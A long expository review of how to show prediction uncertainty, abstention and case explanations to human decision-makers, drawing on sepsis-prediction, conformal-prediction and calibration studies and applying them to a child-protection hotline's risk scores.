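Hospitals have used COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction system from the University of California San Diego that can withhold a score. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) trained and tested it on records of 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at two health systems. The system condenses a patient's measurements and their timing into a short list of numbers, then compares that list with stored examples from patients with and without sepsis. If the match is too poor, it marks the patient as indeterminate. Otherwise, a neural network calculates the risk. The comparison is meant to catch both patients unlike the stored examples and records with too many errors or gaps.

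The system checked each patient repeatedly and produced a score in 75% to 86% of checks. It marked about 20% of checks as indeterminate for patients without sepsis, compared with 8% for those with it. The developers could control the two rates separately because they stored separate examples for each group. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant check marked as indeterminate.

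At the second health system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network, a reduction of about 85%. In the emergency department the reduction was 78%. The models also differ in how they process the data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention. The large reduction in intensive care is also hard to reconcile with the share of alarms there that were correct, which rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both models had raised the same number of true alarms, an 85% cut in false ones would have lifted that share to about 67%, so the two measures probably rely on different ways of counting alarms.

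Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. A nurse who gets no alert may assume the patient is safe. The researchers suggest separating indeterminate cases by reason, so that staff might order more laboratory tests for a patient with many missing values. A hotline could do the same by showing "jail record not found" instead of a blank space.

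### Did abstention save lives?

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022, alerting nurses when it predicted sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from a statistical model of earlier trends. This was a 17% reduction, or about 22 fewer deaths. Hospitals also completed the recommended sepsis treatment steps in 53% of cases, compared with an expected 48%.

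More than half of the estimated reduction comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The actual death rate before the launch was 10.3%, only 0.8 percentage points higher than afterwards. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study did not randomise patients or include a comparison department without COMPOSER over the same months, so other changes during that time may have contributed to the fall.

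Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study can't show that abstention helped. Every patient after the launch had the new model, the new alert and extra attention to sepsis all at once. Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately after more than half of the alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner, which could explain a benefit even if the indeterminate label had no effect. To test abstention itself, a hospital would have to randomise patients or shifts between a version that withholds scores for unfamiliar cases and one that scores everybody.

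### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that checks the clinical notes before it leaves an uncertain case to the nurse. It does this for patients with a COMPOSER score between 0.5 and 0.75, near the usual alert threshold of 0.6. The language model Mixtral 8x7B extracts signs and symptoms from the notes, and a separate calculator uses them to rank possible diagnoses. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert regardless.

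On past records, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of sepsis cases caught barely changed (72.9% and 72.1%). The improvement was similar on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024, where 58.2% of alerts were correct, against 25.1% for COMPOSER alone. The language model caught only 34.4% of cases when it had to identify sepsis from the notes by itself. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so some of these alerts may still have been useful.

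This is much stronger evidence than the earlier comparison of false alarms, because both versions share the same underlying model and the gain comes from how the system handles uncertain cases. The evidence doesn't show whether patients did better. Like the clerk's search for the missing jail record, the approach uses facts that the original model never used, in this case from the notes. A second model limited to the same structured data would have had much less to add.

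### People deciding with prediction sets

Several experiments have tested whether people decide better when they see a prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports the largest, in which 2,751 people sorted distorted images into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. At every competitive coverage level, participants who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could also pick an answer outside it, so the freedom to overrule the system reduced accuracy on average.

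Workers who must choose from a prediction set will make a mistake whenever the right answer is missing from it, even if they would have found that answer alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep such cases below a chosen rate, but found a trade-off with accuracy. At the hotline, a forced choice would be unacceptable because, with the standard 90% sets, it would prevent screeners from investigating 955 of the 1,350 children who were later removed.

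In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered trial in which 450 participants identified objects, emotions in online comments, or types of names. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set with the same coverage as the top three, and they could choose any answer. Accuracy was significantly higher with conformal sets than with the top three on all three tasks. On the emotion task, it was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. The conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

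The conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length also varied with the model's uncertainty, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two helped. People did best when the set contained a single answer. On two of the tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help (67.2% for emotions), so participants would have done better by copying it.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, come closest to testing when a prediction should be withheld. They asked 600 people to label images from 1,000 categories and corrupted some of the images with blur, snow or frost to make them unlike the training data. On easy corrupted images, people with one prediction and its stated confidence were right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for people with a prediction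 set. The results for hard corrupted images depended on the length of the set:

| Average set length | No prediction | One prediction | Ten predictions | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

For the images with the longest prediction sets, people did as well with no prediction as with a set, and clearly better than with one or ten predictions. The researchers suggest withholding predictions in such cases. But for images with sets of about 30 labels, withholding the set would have lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, so a rule to withhold predictions for all unfamiliar images would have been too broad, even in this experiment.

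A system can also show prediction sets for some cases and leave the rest to people. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tested this in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*. Leaving some cases to people made the remaining sets smaller, and participants found these sets more useful than ordinary conformal ones. But Cresswell and colleagues point out that the experimenters hand-picked the images, which invalidates the coverage guarantee.

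Prediction sets can also help some groups more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran three more tasks with 600 people. When participants guessed occupations from photographs, ordinary sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for pictures of younger people and 8% for pictures of older people. Giving every age group the same coverage widened the gap, to a 37% increase for younger people and a 9% decrease for older people. Equal coverage required longer sets for groups that were harder to classify, and longer sets were less helpful. Some differences within groups were not statistically significant, but equal coverage widened the gap in all three tasks. The researchers recommend equalising set length instead.

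### The case against prediction sets

In all these experiments, members of the public chose among at least eight labels, and each item had one correct answer. Hullman and colleagues question whether researchers can learn much about real decisions from success on such tasks. Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally bad, whereas the hotline considers some worse than others. It also judges a decision by its outcome, although a sensible decision can turn out badly.

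Their main objection is that a set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so there is no single best way to use it. They cite a proof that someone who wants to guard against the worst case should pick the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. When a hotline set contains both outcomes, that action is to investigate, because a needless investigation (a harm of 1) is less bad than a missed removal (a harm of 3). With 90% coverage, screeners who followed this rule would investigate the same 1,000 families as under the 0.25 threshold.

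That agreement is a coincidence. At 95% coverage, the cut-off rises to 0.87 and 5,000 sets contain both outcomes, so the same rule would lead to 5,000 investigations. The net benefit would fall from about 193 to about −267, even though nobody's view of the harms had changed. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) proposes designing the sets and the decision rule together, around the losses in question, to fix this. But an agency that can state those losses can already use them to set a threshold for a calibrated probability.

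The coverage guarantee is also easy to misread. In a 2024 blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Hullman noted that prediction sets appeal to doctors because they resemble the lists of possible diagnoses doctors already use. She added that people can misinterpret them as they do p-values. Hullman and colleagues found medical papers that describe the guarantee as "personalized", although it holds only on average over many cases. Of the hotline's referrals with a score of 0.23, only 78% have a set that contains the actual outcome. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual without further assumptions about the data.

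*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) accepts that these methods have had less practical impact than their technical progress would suggest, and argues this is because a prediction is rarely the end goal. At a hotline, the screener still has to combine the model's output with what the caller says. In the previous section, one detail from the caller raised the new referral above the threshold. A screener who saw only "no removal" would have no number to update with that detail.

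## Showing confidence to the worker

An agency that decides to show a score still has to choose what to put on the screen. For the hotline's new referral, the agency has a corrected score of 0.23 and 100 retrained versions of the model, most of which scored the same family between 0.12 and 0.38. The screener is also listening to a caller, so the display has to be short.

### Three numbers called "confidence"

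Displays often confuse how likely an event is with how firm that estimate is, partly because "confidence" can mean at least three things. For the new referral, it could mean the 23% chance of removal. It could also mean the 77% chance of no removal, because many researchers define a model's confidence as the probability of the most likely outcome. Or a developer could write that the recommendation to close the referral has 62% confidence, because 62 of the 100 versions score it below the threshold.

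A screen with "Risk 23%, confidence 77%" would therefore give the screener the same fact twice. Many readers would take the 77% as a sign that the 23% is fairly reliable, even though equally good models give scores from 12% to 38%. The confusion is worse for low scores. A score of 6% has a "confidence" of 94% even if half of the family's history is missing from the record.

### Ways to write the two numbers

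Most formats can express either the chance of the event or the firmness of the estimate. This is how each would look for the new referral:

| Format | Chance of removal | Firmness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 23% | 62% of models agree with the recommendation |
| Frequency | 23 of 100 referrals like this one | 62 of 100 models agree with the recommendation |
| Verbal label | "Medium risk" | "Low confidence" |
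| Range | (none, since a child is either removed or not) | 12% to 38% |
| Dot plot | 100 dots, 23 of them filled in | 20 dots along a scale, 12 below the threshold and 8 above |

A percentage is short and easy to compare with the threshold of 25%. Some researchers prefer frequencies because earlier studies found that people understand them better. To write a frequency, the agency has to state which group it is counting. The hotline has only counted referrals with the same score, so "referrals with this score" is more accurate than "referrals like this one", which could mean families in similar circumstances. Frequencies out of 10 are too coarse, because scores of 0.16 and 0.24 would both become 2 out of 10.

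Verbal labels are quick to read and may suit people who are uncomfortable with numbers, but they don't show the cutoffs between categories. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, chose labels for their experiment partly because earlier studies disagreed about whether 75% counts as high or medium confidence. That disagreement is also an argument against labels, because a developer who labels 75% "high" makes the choice for readers without their knowing that it was disputed.

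In a dot plot of the estimate, each dot stands for an equal share of the possible values, so a reader can count dots instead of judging the area under a curve. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on catching buses in which dot plots led to the most consistent decisions. But if a hotline used dots for both numbers, workers could confuse them, because 23 filled dots out of 100 look much like a plot of 100 models.

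Here is the new referral in percentages:

> Risk of removal within two years: 23% (threshold for investigation: 25%). This estimate is unstable. Comparable models gave 12% to 38%.

And in frequencies:

> Of 100 referrals with this score, about 23 end in removal within two years and 77 do not. Of 100 comparable models, 62 would recommend closing this referral and 38 would recommend investigating it.

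A hurried screener could remember "38 out of 100" from the second version and think it describes the child instead of the models. It would be safer to keep the first sentence and replace the second with "Comparable models disagree about this referral". Even a clear display may go unused, as the percentages in Douglas County did.

### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

In an early test, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age, occupation and marital status. A model that was about 84% accurate did the same task. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

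Those participants trusted the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final predictions did not improve. This is probably because they had little other information to use. Half of all participants had the same facts as the model, and the rest had only one more, the person's marital status. When someone rightly distrusted the model on a hard case, the case was probably hard for them too. A screener with a caller on the line is in a better position because they can learn facts the model lacks. With only 36 people who saw confidence and 36 who did not, the study could also have missed a modest gain.

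A larger study, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), did find a gain. The 445 participants each judged 40 test cases, on either incomes, credit risks or whether students would pass a class. Some had no help, some saw the model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a probability drawn beside it. The prediction alone raised accuracy a great deal. Adding the probability raised it a little more, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy best when they saw the probability.

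In a second experiment with 600 people, the researchers compared a single probability with a distribution of possible probabilities, and a needle with a dot plot. They had predicted that the distribution and the dot plot would work better, but neither made a significant difference. Knowing how likely the outcome was helped people, but there was no sign that knowing how certain that estimate was also helped.

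This is roughly what we would expect from the earlier arithmetic on forced choices, since participants had to pick one of two answers on the spot and couldn't look anything up or ask anyone. An agency that shows a range should therefore give its screeners something they can do when the range is wide.

The benefit in the first experiment may be hard to reproduce in practice. Marusich and colleagues used the true answers to make sure their uncertainty figures were good, and they call their method "reckless and naive" without those answers, which an agency doesn't have for new cases. Even with this advantage, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the probability were more accurate than the model, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone.

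### Pharmacists and doubtful pills

Professionals might make better use of uncertainty than online volunteers. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested this with 30 US pharmacists, who compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with a reference picture and accepted or rejected each one. Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. Fifteen saw the advice as checkmarks for the pills' colour, shape and markings, and the other 15 also saw a histogram of the probabilities behind it. The researchers chose images so that the AI system identified the pills correctly 79% of the time, although the model's usual accuracy is above 98%. The advice was right for 82 of the 100 bottles because three of the bottles it misidentified did contain the wrong pills, and the system advised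 rejecting them.

The table gives the share of correct decisions in each situation, with the number of bottles that each pharmacist saw with AI advice.

| Situation | Bottles | No AI | Checkmarks only | With histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pills, AI advised accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI advised rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, AI advised rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
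| Wrong pills, AI advised accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues describe the histogram as a safeguard against advice to approve the wrong pills, citing 83.3% correct decisions against 76.7%. But each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, and each group had 15 pharmacists, so the claim rests on a difference of two decisions, 25 correct out of 30 against 23.

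Overall, the pharmacists who saw the histogram made slightly more mistakes than those who saw only checkmarks, but they accepted fewer bottles with the wrong pills. Per 100 bottles, they accepted about 1.2 wrong ones and rejected about 5.7 good ones, compared with 2.3 and 3.5 for the checkmark group. The histogram was therefore better if accepting one wrong bottle is worse than rejecting about two good ones, which seems likely. At a real pharmacy, however, far fewer bottles would contain the wrong pills than the study's 24 in 100, so there would be fewer dangerous errors to prevent and more good bottles to reject. The histogram group also worked faster in all four situations, though its members were about seven years younger on average.

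Other recent evidence suggests that uncertainty needs to come with advice on what to do about it. In *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) found that showing uncertainty without guidance did not improve the joint performance of people and AI compared with showing only recommendations. With added guidance on what people and the AI are each good at, participants more often stuck to their own answer when it was right. At the hotline, such guidance could be as short as "This score does not include what the caller has told you."

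### A test of more than calibration

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for 10 of the 20 puzzles.

The researchers called eight items calibrated because the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Seven were miscalibrated, meaning the advice was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated items and 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

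This experiment does not show that recalibrating a score would bring a gain of this size. Calibration requires only that the stated confidence match how often the advice is right. The simulated system was right half the time, so it could have labelled every puzzle "50%" and been perfectly calibrated without helping anybody decide which answers to trust. When a calibrated system gives 80% confidence, one answer in five should be wrong, but in this experiment each of those wrong answers would count as miscalibrated.

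The experiment therefore compared a system whose confidence shows which of its answers are wrong with one whose confidence is misleading. This difference has more to do with resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well scores separate cases, than with calibration. Recalibrating the hotline's scores could not produce labels like these. Each group also contained different puzzles, always in the same order, and no participant saw advice without a label, so the 20 points don't measure the effect of adding confidence labels either.

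The experiment does show that people strongly follow the confidence label. On the researchers' measure, participants were about three times as prone to accept wrong advice when it was labeled high confidence (the miscalibrated items) as when it was labeled low confidence (the calibrated items). Low-confidence labels also led many participants to reject correct advice and keep their own wrong answers. Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful. A hotline that labels a score "high confidence" should expect screeners to follow the score more often, whether or not that confidence is justified.

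### Explaining where the uncertainty comes from

If screeners respond to the amount of uncertainty, knowing its source might help them respond better still. The score already allows for aleatoric uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty is a reason to give the score less weight, as in the earlier example of the supervisor's separate estimate.

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people make this distinction. In their first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a range from a simulated AI system, and could revise their estimates. Half of them read that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

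weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $200,000, gets advice of $300,000 and settles on $250,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Since the advice was a range, the researchers used its midpoint.

People relied less on wider ranges. How the uncertainty was labeled had no significant effect, although reliance may have fallen faster with the epistemic label (p = 0.08). People changed their estimates much less when their first estimate was already inside the range, presumably because they took the range as confirmation.

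The second experiment, with 80 other people and 16 homes, compared a plain range with a range plus separate labels for both kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was almost the same (0.48 and 0.45). Among people who saw the labels, average weight fell from 0.88 when both kinds were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. Again, there was no significant difference between the kinds. An exploratory analysis suggested that people rejected highly uncertain advice outright more often when they saw the separate labels.

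Every participant had completed a tutorial and passed a comprehension test, so busy screeners would probably distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty even less. The study measured reliance, not accuracy, so it can't show whether participants were right to reject the advice. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* points out that popular definitions of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" contradict each other. "Jail record not found" is more precise and more useful to a screener than "high epistemic uncertainty".

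The finding that people rely less on wide ranges seems to conflict with the results of McGrath and colleagues. They asked 190 people to estimate apartment rents and showed them a model's prediction, either alone or with a curve of possible values. Participants who saw a curve ended up closer to the model's prediction than those who didn't, whether the curve was narrow, wide, lopsided or two-peaked.

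A difference in design may explain this. McGrath's participants saw all four types of curve in a tutorial, but each person saw only one type while estimating rents, so they couldn't use its width to judge which predictions to trust more. Holstein's participants could compare wide and narrow ranges during the task. A screener who sees "12% to 38%" needs to know whether a range that wide is normal for the hotline, because otherwise it may only make the score look more scientific.

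### Should the hotline show an honest number?

So far we have assumed that the agency shows its best estimate. Some researchers have tested whether deliberately altering the number leads to better decisions.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) starts from the observation that people often ignore good advice. Participants in its experiments dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm or guessed incomes, choosing between two answers each time. On their own, they were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task. They then saw advice that was about 80% accurate (in fact the average answer of earlier participants), but changed their response only about half the time.

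The researchers trained a model to predict how people would react to advice, then used it to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the most correct answers. If A is the logit of the honest probability, they show

shown = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) × (α|A| + β)))

where α stretches the confidence and β sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 0, the number is honest. With β = 1, the confidence shown for the favoured answer never falls below 73%. Overstating confidence in this way improved people's final accuracy across the four tasks.

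That makes sense when the advice is better than the person's own judgment and the aim is to pick the likelier answer. At the hotline it would be harmful, because the formula pushes probabilities away from 50% and the hotline's threshold is 25%. With α = 1 and β = 1, the new referral's 23% would become 10%, and a referral at 35%, which the agency wants to investigate, would appear as 17%, well below the threshold.

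Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, adjusted probabilities for a different reason. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

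The researchers used γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans. By this formula, a screener would react to 23% as if it were 28%. For the screener to react as if the figure were 23%, the hotline would have to show about 17%.

In one experiment, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers. Ordinary recalibration cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people's actions followed the predictions about as closely as before. When the researchers also adjusted the calibrated probabilities for how people perceive them, actions followed the predictions significantly more closely. People's stated trust in the model did not change.

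Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people followed the predictions but did not test whether they made better decisions. Their adjustment would also be unnecessary at a hotline that shows its threshold. A screener who perceives a 23% score as higher than it is would perceive a 25% threshold the same way, and would still see that the score is below it.

A third challenge to showing calibrated probabilities comes from an experiment on learning. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with the correct answers, then with predictions from a model that was 94% accurate, and finally took a test without help. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which understated how often it was right. Another saw calibrated probabilities, and the third saw only "cancer"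 or "no cancer" labels.

Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its average calibration error, on the Brier score's reliability scale, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups hardly changed. Classification accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group. The cautious numbers made people less certain in general, but there was no sign that they had learned which cells were difficult.

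The participants were right about 70% of the time and tended to be overconfident. A model that is right 94% of the time can give probabilities close to 0 and 1 and still be well calibrated, but a novice who copies that certainty will be overconfident. This is less of a problem for the hotline, because its corrected scores run only from 0.06 to 0.50. Workers who copy the certainty of those scores would be more cautious than if they copied the raw scores, which reached 0.70.

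None of this makes a good case for secretly altering a family's score. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can mislead users and call the method unsuitable for practical use. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* also rejects covert misreporting. It proposes keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any altered number as a teaching aid. An agency could follow this by using cautious numbers in training exercises on old cases and accurate ones on live calls.

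Fregosi and colleagues add that exaggerated confidence may work as a nudge on simple tasks but can increase overreliance when the stakes are high. An altered score would raise the same worry at the hotline, because it would push screeners towards the model even when the caller had given them a good reason to depart from it. Screeners could no longer use the displayed score to weigh benefits against harms, and supervisors reviewing a decision would need to know both the original and the altered score for the child. If screeners found out that scores were being altered, they might start discounting every score by a guessed amount.

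### How the display changes the worker's own confidence

Showing workers a model's confidence can also change how confident they are in their own judgement. In a randomised experiment, Li and colleagues found in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) that people's self-confidence commonly moved towards the AI system's confidence, and that the shift could last after they stopped using the system. For most participants, the shift made their confidence a worse guide to their own accuracy. The same thing probably happened to the group shown cautious probabilities in the blood-cell experiment, with a better result because the model's uncertainty happened to suit them.

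This matters because a worker deciding whether to follow a score has to compare how good the score is for this case with how good their own judgement is. Suppose a screener is right about 70% of the time on calls from schools, and normally asks a colleague about the doubtful ones. After months of seeing "90% confidence" beside the scores, the screener may feel 90% sure of calls that are no easier than before, and stop asking colleagues. A tool that nearly always showed low confidence could make an experienced screener doubt a sound judgement.

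The shift isn't always harmful. In the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people's self-confidence tracked their accuracy better when they saw probabilities. But those participants learned the right answer after every case, while the model's help was still on the screen. Hotline screeners wait two years for an outcome, if they hear about it at all, so little in their daily work would correct any misplaced confidence they got from the tool.

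A common suggestion is to have workers record their own judgement before they see the score. This won't necessarily stop them from shifting towards the model, since people in the blood-cell experiment gave their own estimate before each prediction and still did so. But it would give the agency a record of what screeners thought and how sure they were. Once the outcomes are known, analysts can check the screeners' calibration as they do the model's, and tell screeners if their confidence has risen without a matching rise in accuracy.

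## Producing an explanation for a single case

A screener who knows that a score is uncertain may still have no idea what produced it. A case explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular score to a particular person. The Douglas County screen showed no reasons, so when caseworkers disagreed with a score, they came up with their own explanations for it. According to Eiermann and colleagues, they usually said that the model put too much weight on old records or lacked context. They may well have been right, but the screen gave them no way to check.

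### Adding up the factors

The simplest explanations come from additive models such as logistic regression, where each factor adds a separate amount to the log-odds (the logit used earlier for recalibration). Nobody has to estimate these contributions, because they are the model's own arithmetic. Suppose the hotline's new referral differs from the average referral in only three ways:

| Factor | Contribution to log-odds | Effect on the odds |
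|---|---|---|
| Baseline (average referral) | −2.05 | |
| Three earlier referrals | +0.80 | × 2.2 |
| A caregiver's own record | +0.60 | × 1.8 |
| Child's age | −0.20 | × 0.8 |
| Total | −0.85 | |

Log-odds of −0.85 convert to the raw score of 0.30. The screener opens the three earlier referrals and sees that one belongs to another family. With two referrals, their contribution drops to +0.50, the total log-odds to −1.15 and the raw score to 0.24. Logistic recalibration gives log-odds of −0.62 + 0.725 × (−1.15) = −1.45, so the corrected score falls from 0.23 to 0.19.

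The recommendation is still to close the referral, and the case for closing it is now stronger. At 0.19, a detail from the caller has to raise the odds of removal by about 42% to justify an investigation, compared with about 12% at 0.23.

A factor list exposes wrong data better than it exposes the other four faults, because a worker can recognise a listed fact as false. Missing data is harder to spot. If a parent's jail record failed to link, the list would at most show a small reduction in the score for having spent no time in jail, and nothing would look out of place.

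The table breaks down the raw score, but the screener sees the corrected one. Logistic recalibration multiplies every contribution by 0.725, so the contributions to the corrected score are +0.58, +0.44 and −0.15, from a baseline of −2.11. The contributions couldn't be rescaled this way after isotonic regression, because that correction isn't a straight line on the log-odds scale.

Contributions don't convert to fixed percentage points. A contribution of 0.80 takes an average referral from 11% to 22%, but it would take one already at 30% to 49%. Bars of different lengths are therefore safer than a label such as "+11%".

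### Shapley values

In a tree-based model or a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so there are no separate amounts to read off. The usual solution comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Software called SHAP applies it to predictions. Imagine starting from the average prediction and adding the family's facts one at a time, noting how much each one changes the result. The changes depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over every possible order:

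φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out factor i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the factors in S have this family's values and the remaining factors have values from other cases, known as background data.

Suppose a tree-based model adds 0.40 to the log-odds for the three referrals alone, 0.20 for the caregiver's record alone, and 1.40 for both together. The referrals add 0.40 if they are counted first and 1.20 if they are counted second, so their Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.80. The caregiver's record adds 0.20 or 1.00, so its Shapley value is 0.60.

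These figures match those in the additive model, so the screener would see the same list. But suppose the caregiver's record also turned out to be someone else's, and the software replaced it with average values. With the three referrals still counted, the raw score would fall to 0.19 in the additive model and 0.14 in the tree-based one. Subtracting the listed contribution can therefore give the wrong score, so the software should recalculate it after any correction.

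For a linear model the order makes no difference, and Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives the simple form that results:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the factor's weight and xᵢ its value. If each earlier referral has a weight of 0.30 and the average family has a third of a referral, three referrals contribute 0.30 × (3 − 1/3) = 0.80.

Comparing a family with an average can make a risk factor look protective. MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* explains that three past referrals may lower a child's score if the children in the database had far more on average. Suppose the hotline took its background data from families with an average of five referrals. Three referrals would then contribute 0.30 × (3 − 5) = −0.60, the baseline would rise to −0.65, and the score would still be 0.30. The largest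 risk factor would now appear protective, although the model and the family had not changed. A factor list should therefore state which group the family is being compared with.

Calculating an exact Shapley value for one factor in a model with d factors requires going through 2^(d−1) sets of factors, which is far too many when d is over a hundred. Linear and tree-based models have exact shortcuts. For other models, the software has to sample the sets, so two runs can give different values.

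### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that would alter the recommendation. Software finds one by trying different changes and keeping the smallest that crosses the threshold. For the new referral as first recorded, a fourth earlier referral would raise the corrected score from 0.23 to 0.27 and change the recommendation to investigating. This shows the screener that the case is close to the threshold and gives them a reason to check the referral history first, since a single error there could change the recommendation.

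To find the smallest change for a counterfactual, someone has to decide whether one more referral is a bigger change than two years of age. Thackshanaramana points out that people with the same classification may also get different advice about what would have to change, depending on which type of model the agency chose.

An explanation based on similar cases finds the past referrals nearest to the new one, using a measure of distance between records, and shows what happened to those children. If even the nearest referrals are far away, the new case is unlike the training data. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues identified unusual referrals this way, by counting how many past referrals fell within a set distance of each one.

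A large set of neighbours could also reveal miscalibration, but a screen has room for only a few, and Kawakami and colleagues showed three. If the risk is 23%, there is a 46% chance (0.77³) that none of three similar children was removed. Three reassuring outcomes are therefore almost no evidence about the risk, though a screener may well remember them better than the score.

The distance measure also affects which cases count as similar. In *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues describe explanation screens for child-protection workers. One screen found similar cases by weighting all factors equally, so two children could be matched on factors that barely affect the score.

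### What a factor list leaves out

A list of factors behind a score can include only what is in the data. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a child with serious behavioural-health diagnoses who had received services in another county. The child's score was low, but staff still had to screen the case in. A factor list would have explained the low score faithfully without including the diagnoses.

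A list can also add up exactly to a miscalibrated score. In the earlier multicalibration example, families who had recently moved got scores that were far too high, and no line in their lists would have looked wrong.

An explanation also doesn't show the model's instability. The hotline's 100 versions of the model disagreed about the new referral as first recorded, but the list for any one version looks equally definite. Miller and Blume warn that an explanation may reflect an arbitrary choice among equally good models, so someone who audits the model through its explanations could be studying a chance result of training.

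A contribution also doesn't show that a factor causes harm. The +0.60 for a caregiver's record may partly reflect poverty, or closer attention from the agency. In the Sibyl study, a screener noticed that missing birth dates for two parents appeared as a large protective factor, "which I can't imagine is protective". This may be because parents without birth dates are harder to match to their records, so their histories look shorter. If so, the explanation described the model correctly and exposed a fault in the data, but a less sceptical reader would have taken it as evidence that the family was at lower risk.

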